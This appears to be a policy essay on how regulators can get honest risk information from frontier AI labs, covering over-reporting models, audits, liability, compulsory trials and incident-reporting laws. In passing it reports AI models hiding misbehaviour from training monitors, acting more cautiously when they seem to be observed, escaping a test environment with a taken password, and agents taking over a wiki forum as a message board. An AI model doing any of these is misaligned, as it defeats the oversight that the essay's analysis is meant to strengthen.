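*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006, final version 2011) models such a bank. The bank checks each transfer, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to file a report. The report is short, so the bank can't convey how strong its suspicion is, and nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. The government then decides which transfers to investigate.

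Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 50 of which are money laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time. It flags 140 transfers, 45 of which are laundering. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, about one in three reports involves laundering. If it reports all 1,000, the share falls to one in 20, and the reports don't help investigators identify which transfers are laundering.

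Whether the bank does this depends on the fine. Assume that a report costs it $100 and that the government catches a tenth of the laundering that banks don't report. Ignoring the cost of the checks, reporting a flagged transfer pays off if the fine is above about $3,100. Reporting an unflagged one pays off only if the fine is above $172,000, because just 5 of the 860 unflagged transfers are laundering. The reports are useful if the fine is between those two amounts, but above $172,000 the bank reports everything.

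If the government investigates harder and catches a fifth of unreported laundering, the upper limit falls to $86,000. A fine of $100,000, which used to produce useful reports, now produces too many reports to be useful. Takáts therefore recommends lowering fines when laundering becomes more harmful, because governments will already be investigating it more, though legislators usually raise them.

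The American evidence fits this theory without proving it. Banks' reports rose by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of how much money was laundered stayed roughly level. The Treasury agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing", saying that banks were filing whether or not they suspected anything. But prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and nobody can measure laundering well.

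Studies of other countries have mixed results. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and got worse in most countries after banks had to rely more on their own judgment, though not in the Netherlands. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded from Italian data for 2009 to 2012 that banks probably did file too many false alarms, but also missed fewer real cases. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the additional reports were not all poor ones. Inspections seem to have worked better than Takáts would expect of larger fines, perhaps because an inspector can ask how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine only penalizes the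 bank for missing a case.

AI labs are less likely than banks to flood regulators with reports, because there are few labs and they can attach logs that show what happened and what the lab knew. An official can read a dozen reports of escapes, even if half turn out to be harmless. A flood is more likely if labs must also report near misses or alerts from automated monitoring, because a lab running thousands of copies of a model could generate more of these in a day than a state office could read in a year.

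### Too many pages

A single report can also contain so much material that regulators miss the important parts. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines how US agencies write technical rules, mostly on pollution. An agency has to consider every comment it receives, while the people who send comments bear none of the burden of reading them. Courts also encourage participants to raise every possible point. Wagner calls the result information capture, in which a party gains control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what it submits. This can happen even if the party doesn't intend to manipulate the agency, and even if officials are determined to resist industry. Public interest groups drop out because they lack the resources to keep up, so the agency hears mainly from the companies it regulates.

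One trade association's comments took up about a foot and a half of shelf space. When the dispute reached an appeals court that limited the length of briefs, the association cut its case to 100 pages. It later conceded that on many of the issues it dropped, "we were just whining". The association could have dropped them much earlier, but nothing had required it to.

Wagner's evidence is about comments on draft rules, which officials may be less free to skim than a safety report. But the incentives are similar. In documentation as long as Anthropic's, a lab could mention a danger on page 240 and truthfully say it had disclosed it. An official with a small staff might learn more from a ten-page report.

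Page limits are one of Wagner's remedies. For AI reports, a state could ask for a short summary with the evidence attached, and treat a serious danger that appears only in the attachments as unreported. It could also sort reports by severity, so that it looks at an escape the same day and receives minor alerts as a quarterly count. Both steps would leave the detailed evidence available to anyone who needs it.

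Takáts would also charge banks a fee for each report, so that they consider the attention it uses up. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without raising banks' total costs. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of a report and raise the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything from $172,000 to $344,000. Takáts also suggests exempting banks that report well from fines for a period.

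A fee on AI labs would be riskier, because it would add to the cost of reporting a danger and so give them another reason not to test. Measures against concealment can also cause over-reporting. The previous section's calculations implied that it would take a very large fine to make Pelham report its April escape, and a fine that large would also encourage it to report every trivial alert. The sensible compromise is probably to charge for trivial reports only where reports are numerous and easy to produce, as with automated alerts, and never to charge for a mistaken report of a serious danger.

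### Who decides what to call it

Pelham could describe its April escape as "unauthorized access by an AI system", "a fault in the test environment" or "a test that ended early", and all three could be accurate. The choice of description may determine whether the law requires a report, and it will certainly affect how worried the official is.

It also makes labs hard to compare. Imagine Pelham and a rival each have ten odd events in a year, of which two are clearly serious, four are clearly trivial, and four could go either way. If Pelham reports only the two serious events and its rival also reports the four borderline ones, the rival looks three times as dangerous. That may well lead the rival to report fewer borderline events the next year.

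Coglianese and colleagues explain why firms withhold information from regulators. As in the ratchet effect, what a regulator learns from one firm can lead to stricter rules, but here the rules apply to the whole industry, so every firm benefits if all of them stay silent. But a firm that can control a risk cheaply may want the regulator to know about that risk, since a strict rule would hurt its rivals more. OpenAI's request that California require safeguards it had already paid for may be an example.

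Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for a willing firm before they compel anyone. A willing source will answer follow-up questions and explain how one fact relates to another, whereas a firm under a legal order tends to answer only what it was asked. Mandatory reporting has the advantage of reaching firms with bad news as well as good. But the regulator has to know what to ask, and it is hard to prove that a partial answer left something out. When the drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell Oraflex in the United States, it failed to disclose deaths associated with the drug overseas. About 50 people in the US reportedly died before it came off the market.

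Firms also describe the same thing differently to different audiences. When the Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that tobacco companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes, its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters for weeks and found nothing useful. The agency found better evidence in patent applications, where the companies had boasted of new ways to control nicotine levels. An official who doubts Pelham's account of its model could likewise read what Pelham tells customers and investors.

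Their analysis mostly treats disclosure as a choice between telling everything and telling nothing, and sets aside framing and selective release, so it explains why a lab would want to play down an escape better than how an official could detect it. Regulators could partly remedy this by asking for facts instead of labels, such as how long the model was outside, what it could reach there, who noticed and how. Pelham would find it harder to slant those answers than to choose a mild name for the event. Regulators could also require a log with one line for each event a lab decided not to report, including its reasons, and then ask about some of them.

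The lab also chooses when to describe a problem as "fixed". Labs often respond to misbehavior by retraining the model and withholding reward whenever a monitor catches the misbehavior. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows mathematically that this penalty can teach a model to hide the behavior, if hiding it reduces the model's reward by less than the penalty would and still earns more reward than honest work. In one illustrative run, the share of cases flagged by the monitor used in training fell about tenfold, while an independent monitor still flagged six times as many. A lab that saw only the first result could tell the government in good faith that it had solved the problem.

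These penalties fall on AI models, so the paper isn't evidence that fines make companies hide things. It is also unclear how often the effect occurs, because in the real training runs that Hochberg reanalyzed, signs of cheating were rarer under harsher penalties. But the proposal that follows from the effect is useful even if the effect is rare. A report should state what the lab changed, whether it penalized the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result.

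Hochberg also points out that developers hold most of the evidence and choose what to reveal and when. When the press revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over an obscure German wiki forum to use as a message board, the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Existing laws may not consistently cover near misses or failures that later training has hidden, so a lab could stay silent about some of these without breaking any rule.

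### Cost, secrecy and size

Coglianese and colleagues also raise the objection that reporting is burdensome. Requests for information are unpopular when they take a lot of work to answer, and Congress has limited them by making federal agencies get approval before they put the same questions to more than ten companies. OpenAI made a related complaint in its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, which objected to inconsistent rules in different states. Such rules would also mean describing the same event several times on different forms. A common form would solve most of this problem. The remaining work is small for the largest labs, because they already have most of the facts on file. Delays and lost research time are likely to be a far greater burden on them than paperwork.

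Secrecy is a more serious concern. In Ding's model, a rival learns from a public warning that it is behind. Hochberg says reports should leave out details that a model could use to evade monitoring systems. A lab might also fear that an official will leak how it trains its models, and Coglianese and colleagues note that a firm usually can't take information back once it has handed it over. If a report carries even a 5% chance of exposing a secret worth 100 to Pelham, that alone adds 5 to the report's expected cost, enough to remove Pelham's reason to test in the earlier example.

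But much of what an official needs is not a trade secret. Pelham can say how long its model was loose and what the model reached without revealing how it was trained. A state could collect those facts from every lab and look at sensitive material only when it has a specific reason, perhaps on the lab's premises so that no copy leaves. Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators need some privacy in their dealings with firms to learn anything useful. But that privacy also keeps outsiders from checking whether a regulator acted on what she heard, and Wagner's work shows how easily industry comes to dominate when few others can follow the discussion.

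The last objection is that such rules favor large companies, a point Darren Kimura raised about OpenAI's support for a stronger SB 53. Part of the advantage is that large companies can spread the expense over more revenue. A reporting team that costs $2 million a year takes 0.4% of revenue at a lab that earns $500 million and 4% at one that earns $50 million. Legislators can exempt small companies or ask less of them, but they might then miss a small lab with a dangerous model. They could reduce that risk by requiring a short incident form from every developer and longer periodic reports only from large ones.

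An exemption doesn't reduce the advantage Wagner describes, which comes from having enough lawyers and engineers to take part at every stage. The large labs that file the reports will also advise the state on what the forms should cover. If the official learns mainly from OpenAI what monitoring involves, she will probably design a form that suits OpenAI's systems. She could ask smaller labs and outside researchers the same questions she asks OpenAI before she settles on a form, and keep the draft short enough for them to read.

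## The case for government testing, independent audit and rules that need less information

However well the official designs her form, Pelham will still be the one filling it in. She could instead have the government or an outside auditor examine the model directly. Or she could choose a rule that works tolerably well even if she never learns what Pelham knows, such as making labs pay for the harm they cause.

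### Government testers

The United States already has an office that tests frontier models before their public release. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to do the same. The center has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Labs often provide versions without safety guardrails so that testers can check whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack.

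Direct testing deals with two weaknesses of reports. Outside testers decide what to look for and how hard to push the model, so Pelham can't avoid bad news by declining to look for it or get a reassuring result by running a weak test. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, does similar work. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods already public.

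Both institutes got their access by agreement. Britain set up its institute without the legal power to demand a model. According to The Next Web, no US statute requires testing before release, and labs can withdraw from their agreements at any time. The US center can't block a release or compel a lab to disclose anything. If Pelham found its model dangerous, it could legally release the model without submitting it for testing.

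An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a more formal process, in which labs would submit models up to 30 days before public release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the process is voluntary, that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't check which models qualify for review or what the testers look for.

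Labs still have strong reasons to cooperate. In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. This was one of the government's most forceful interventions. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that it began when Amazon flagged a way around the models' safeguards, and that government and industry had no agreed standard for how serious such a flaw had to be to warrant action. A lab that has watched this will want to keep officials happy, but it may also want to show them no more than it has to.

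Testing before release also starts late. A 30-day review of Astra would have begun on August 4, about two weeks after OpenAI began running training experiments on models of that class. Under such a process, a lab would never have to submit a model it didn't release, however much it used the model internally.

Even with early access, testers can examine only the model, not the company. They can measure how often Pelham's model breaks into a hardened server, but not whether Pelham's staff read the resulting alerts. The model may also behave differently with testers than with other people. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user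 appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In an independent audit, an outside body checks a firm's claims using evidence the public does not see. The audit can cover what the company does as well as what its model can do. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work.

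The accord set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. All of this is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor that does not start work until summer.

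A lab could also hire an undemanding assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab could hire the consultants who designed its controls to check a small part of the system, while another gave full access to assessors with no ties to it, and both would have met the same commitment. Desai's company sells audits of this kind and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

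*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a column by another auditor, warns that auditors who do the work properly risk losing business to those who don't. Suppose a thorough audit of Pelham costs $5 million and a superficial one costs $1 million. The superficial audit saves Pelham $4 million and is less likely to find anything embarrassing. If the public can't tell the two apart, Pelham has no reason to buy the better one, and thorough auditors can go out of business without anyone taking a bribe.

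Some labs have offered more than the accord calls for. Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into Anthropic and giving them the right to publish what they find. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would welcome such evaluators. The article also covers a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement.

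Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. Auditors who work alongside the staff would have that access. But Chiodo also expects them to find it hard to criticize employees they share an office with and join for Friday drinks, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary or security-sensitive material. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but outsiders would struggle to tell why a paragraph was missing.

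### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state had long required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as the AI companies will under the accord. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results of a two-year trial of a different system, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator.

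The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers picked about half at random for the new system. In that half, they assigned the auditors at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient auditor or withhold payment from a strict one. Engineers who didn't work for the auditors repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring auditors as before.

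Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, which strongly suggests that many were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful when the plant didn't pay them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest people.

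The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate reading because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so those left out show what the others would have done without it.

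The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how much checking was done all at once, so it is weak evidence for any one of these changes by itself. A government that assigned auditors at random but let labs keep paying them might see a much smaller benefit.

### Do AI audits have the same features?

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Does anyone repeat the checks? |
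|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central fund | Yes, at a random sample of plants |
| White House accord | The lab | The lab | The companies have announced no such step |
| US testing before release | The government, if the lab takes part | The government | No public arrangement |

On these points the accord looks like Gujarat's old system. It may be weaker, because Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit to measure against. Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Without one, an auditor can go easy on a lab by leaving out the difficult tests, without having to write down a false number.

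Government testing does better than independent audit on who chooses and pays the tester, but it covers only the model. A state could combine the two by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them by lot and paying them from a levy on all the labs. Second teams could then repeat some of the work. This might be easier with AI than with smoke, which changes from day to day, because a lab can save an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. If the first team reported two successful break-ins in twenty attempts and the second got fifteen, there would be good grounds for suspicion. But a second team can't repeat a check on whether anyone was reading the alerts in April. There may also be too few qualified auditors for a lottery to make much difference, especially if, as Chiodo thinks, an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team.

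Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the market for AI auditors. The simpler one, AB 1405, proposed that auditors enroll with a state agency that would take complaints about their misconduct. It also included rules on conflicts of interest. This would help the public identify a bad auditor after something had gone wrong, but the lab would still choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that led to the problems in Gujarat.

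SB 813 was more ambitious, drawing on the idea of a regulatory market, in which the government licenses private bodies to do much of the regulating. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues for such markets, saying that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough and that letting industry write the standards takes decisions about values away from elected governments. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a version by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which each licensed body publishes a safety standard and audits its members once a year. Developers can choose whether to join, and those that earn a certificate can't be held liable when someone else misuses their model. SB 813, in its 2025 form, similarly offered certified developers some protection in court.

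The protection gives labs a reason to submit to an audit, which the accord lacks. It also makes an easy certificate very valuable. If labs can choose between verification bodies, a lenient body will attract customers unless the state takes away its license, and the state may not find out in time. Suppose each lab certified by a strict body has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and each lab certified by a lenient one has a 3% chance. If each body certifies five labs, the strict body has a 95% chance of a year without accidents and the lenient one 86%. It could take decades to tell the bodies apart by their accident records, so the state would have to repeat some of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

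### Making labs pay for harm

An audit replaces the lab's account with someone else's, while strict liability lets regulators do without one until something goes wrong. A lab that must pay for any harm its model causes has reason to use what it knows about the model, so regulators don't have to know how dangerous the model is or what a repair would cost. But a court must be able to establish afterward that the harm happened, how large it was and which model caused it. If a criminal gang used an AI model to shut down a hospital network, the court might easily establish the harm and its size but be unable to identify the model.

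The other difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Say Pelham has $2 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A $50 million repair would remove the danger. The expected harm is $200 million, so the repair is worth making. But the most Pelham can lose is $2 billion, so the danger costs it only $20 million on average, and it would rather take the risk. Raising the legal penalty makes no difference, because Pelham couldn't pay that either.

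Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that had to cover the full $20 billion would charge Pelham at least $200 million before the repair and much less after it, so it would want to inspect the model itself. The official would then rely on the insurer to measure the danger. But *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. If no insurer will sell the cover, requiring it amounts to a ban.

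### A lower penalty for careful testing

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, ask how a regulator can influence a firm's testing when the penalty is capped. In their model, a firm starts with a private hunch about whether its product is dangerous. It can then pay to watch a stream of noisy evidence, which tends to drift up if the product is dangerous and down if it is safe. The firm launches the product if the evidence drops far enough and abandons it if the evidence rises too far. The regulator learns nothing unless the product does damage. She then sees how strong the evidence of safety was at launch and can impose a penalty up to a limit that is smaller than the damage.

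The maximum penalty isn't always the best choice, even though it brings the firm closest to bearing the full cost. Poggi and Strulovici show that firms facing it would still launch on weaker evidence than they should whenever the damage is larger relative to society's benefit than the maximum penalty is relative to the firm's profit. The regulator can't punish careless firms any harder, but she can give firms a reason to be careful by reducing the penalty for those that are.

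Suppose Pelham's new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and would earn $20 million. A dangerous model does $200 million of damage, of which Pelham can pay at most $60 million. A thorough test costs $8 million and catches nine in ten dangerous models, and Pelham abandons any model it catches.

| | Pelham's average gain without the test | Pelham's average gain with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 for any damage | 8 | 7.2 |
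| Penalty of 60 without the test, 10 with it | 8 | 8.2 |

With a flat penalty of 60, Pelham skips the test. It runs the test if the penalty after a thorough test is below 20. If we count Pelham's profit as the model's only benefit, society on average loses 20 if Pelham launches the model untested and gains 4.4 if it tests first.

This reverses the effect of the reporting duty that led Pelham to stop testing, under which a bad result cost the lab money as soon as it had to report it. A bad result now costs nothing extra if the lab abandons the model, and a record of thorough testing reduces the penalty if the model does damage anyway. The regulator also doesn't need to ask firms about their hunches. Poggi and Strulovici prove that a single published scale of penalties can achieve any result the regulator could get by offering a menu of contracts beforehand. Under any such scale, the firms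 with the most reason to worry about their product do the most checking.

The regulator does need an honest record of what the firm knew at launch. Such evidence can come long after the damage. In the lead paint case that Poggi and Strulovici start from, a California court held paint makers responsible in 2019 for damage done before the US banned lead paint in 1978, on the ground that they had known of the dangers long before the ban. Their model assumes that the regulator sees the firm's evidence accurately after the damage. But a lab facing a large penalty might delete an alarming test log, so the law would have to make labs store dated records where they can't alter them. Even accurate evidence is no use after a harm that nobody could repair or survive.

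### A choice between audit and liability

Liability can also discourage products that would have done good. Fryer writes that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than human managers did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. He proposes two regulatory tracks meant to sort companies by how safe they are, with safe firms accepting an audit and others accepting strict liability. The design draws on Baron and Myerson's schedule, in which a firm's choice reveals what it knows.

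Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm and a careless lab has a 10% chance. Under strict liability, they would pay an average of $10 million and $50 million. An audit costs $4 million and frees a lab from liability, but the auditors would make the careless lab spend another $60 million on repairs. The careful lab chooses the audit, since $4 million is less than $10 million. The careless lab chooses liability, since $50 million is less than $64 million. The official can tell which lab is which from their choices, without having to find out beforehand. If the repairs cost only $30 million, both labs would choose the audit. She could no longer tell them apart, but the careless lab would have fixed its model.

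The sorting fails if the labs can't pay for the harm. If each lab had only 100 to lose, the careful one would expect to pay 2 under strict liability and the careless one 10, so both would choose liability and neither would be audited. The sorting also fails if the auditors are like those in Gujarat's old system, because the careless lab would then pay 4 for an audit, pass it and escape liability as well. So the official needs trustworthy auditors, labs with enough money or insurance, and a rough idea of how much harder an audit would be on a careless lab. The labs also have to know whether they are careful or careless, and a lab that has barely tested its model may not know.

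### A limit that holds however the firm learns

AI companies often argue that they learn about the dangers as they go and will stop if they find a serious one. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator who doesn't know how true this is. A firm develops a technology in steps that can't be undone. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm may privately learn which as it proceeds. The firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, who doesn't know what it will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything.

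The regulator therefore looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns. That rule lets the firm develop freely up to a hard limit. Below the limit, she can let the firm decide when to stop, because it is more willing to take risks than she is, and if it has seen enough to stop, she would want it to stop too. A tax on each step would only distort that decision.

The limit protects against a problem Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a lab starts with a 10% suspicion that its technology is harmful, and a harmful technology has a 5% chance of causing a visible accident at each step. After ten steps without an accident, the suspicion falls to about 6%. If the lab is willing to continue at anything below 12% and the regulator only below 5%, the lab carries on, more confident after each step, while the regulator would have stopped it if she had seen the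 same evidence. This pattern is plausible for any danger that appears rarely and suddenly. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that without a hard limit, even a small difference in attitudes to risk can lead to arbitrarily bad results for the regulator.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo have the regulator raise the limit as she becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lower it as she becomes less confident. She relies on her own information rather than the firm's assurances, so the firm gains nothing by exaggerating. Unlike the rules that the ratchet effect undermines, this one doesn't require her to promise anything about the future. Stopping early wouldn't win the firm a softer rule, because she would take its decision to stop as a sign that the technology had already gone further than she wanted.

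The drawback is that a safe technology also has to stop at the limit until the regulator learns enough to raise it, so a regulator who learns slowly could hold back a useful technology for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, and they defend it only for risky technologies such as AI.

The regulator also has to be able to measure how far the firm has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of calculations used in training as one measure. She could check that against chip purchases and electricity bills more easily than she could check a lab's opinion of its model. But labs keep getting more capability out of the same number of calculations, so a limit that was cautious in January may no longer be cautious by December. A limit on one kind of model may also just move the work to other models, as happened when OpenAI restricted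 Astra and others took up most of the computing power. And she can't tell whether a model is over the limit if she doesn't know it exists.

### Compulsory trials

Under a hard limit, everyone has to wait for the regulator to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a way for her to learn faster. They consider developers who are sincerely more optimistic about their products than the rest of society. Suppose Pelham would earn 30 from a release, expects it to do harm worth 10, and would have to pay for whatever harm occurs, so it goes ahead. The regulator expects harm of 50, so in her view the release loses 20. She could charge Pelham five times the actual harm, which would make it act as though it shared her view. But if Pelham really expected harm of 40, the same charge would lead it to expect a bill of 200 and give up products that were worth releasing. She would therefore have to know how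 much harm Pelham expects to set the right charge.

Under their alternative, the regulator first either permits the release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, she uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the product to everyone or must withdraw it. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome for society, and she never has to know what the developer believes because she makes the decision herself.

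A trial is worth running because a few users can reveal a lot. In the model, the harm grows in proportion to the number of users, while the chance of learning something rises quickly at first and then levels off. With one plausible choice of numbers, a trial with a million users would be certain to settle the question, and a trial with 10,000 would have a 10% chance of settling it while doing 1% of the harm. Financial regulators already allow similar trials. Britain's regulator began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

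The official still has to estimate the danger herself to decide which AI models need a trial. She also needs the results. In the formal model these are public, but a lab that ran its own trial would hold the logs, and she would again have to rely on the lab's report unless her testers or an auditor could read the logs. She also needs the power to order a withdrawal, which the Commerce Department's center doesn't have.

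Trials before public release and withdrawal afterwards don't work well for some AI risks. If one user in a million would try to make a pathogen, a trial with 10,000 users will probably miss that person, and a trial that included them could cause a disaster. No one can withdraw a model once a lab has published its weights or a thief has copied them. A trial before public release also comes too late to prevent harm that happens while only the lab is using the model.

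Labs sometimes run trials without being told to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a restricted group, under the name Project Glasswing, partly to learn about its risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would do this. Requiring a trial would have changed little at Anthropic that month, but it would matter more at a lab confident enough to skip one.

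## What the reporting laws require and which events they reach

Governments have asked frontier labs for reports far more often than for audits or trials. The first such duty in the United States came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. It used a Korean War-era defense law to make companies tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests. Because the order covered plans, the official would have known about Pelham's model before training began, which would have got her out of the jurisdiction circle. But the order didn't cover incidents, and the government never finished the detailed rule for collecting the reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

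*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the computing thresholds in later state bills to Biden's order. It finds broad agreement that labs should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Governments disagree much more about which companies, models and harms to cover.

### The laws in force and on the way

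California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on its risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

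New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. An earlier version tied incident reports to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The final version instead uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

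Illinois's SB 315, which won approval in the first half of 2026, also uses California's definition. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires outside evaluation of frontier models, which legislators in both of those states considered and then dropped.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. A voluntary code of practice explains how the makers of the most capable models can comply with the Act.

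| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same companies | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; regulators can add smaller models |
| Routine disclosures | Safety framework, public report before release, summaries of internal risk assessments | Same framework and public report | Safety framework and model report, sent to the EU's AI Office |
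| Reporting threshold | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights rules, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | No undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
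| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal deployment | Risk summaries cover it; incident reports must mention it | Incident reports must mention it | Doubtful if the model isn't on the EU market |
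| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

New York gives labs 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but how strict each deadline is depends a lot on when the clock starts. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York's deadline as running from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a lab could spend three months deciding whether its model had deceived it and still file on time. California's deadline runs from discovery, which leaves less room for delay, though a lab could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until it knows the event was one.

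The state laws require little detail. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a New York incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. California's requirements are about as brief, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If Pelham's April escape were reportable, Pelham could write that a model in internal use had taken a password and spent an hour outside its test environment, and add a sentence on why this qualified. The official still wouldn't know whether anyone had read the alerts. The EU's code calls for more detail, including the chain of events and an analysis of the causes.

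California keeps these reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law, though the state can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries. This arrangement is close to the confidential reporting duty that did best in Ding's model, provided that labs have to report the events that matter.

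### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

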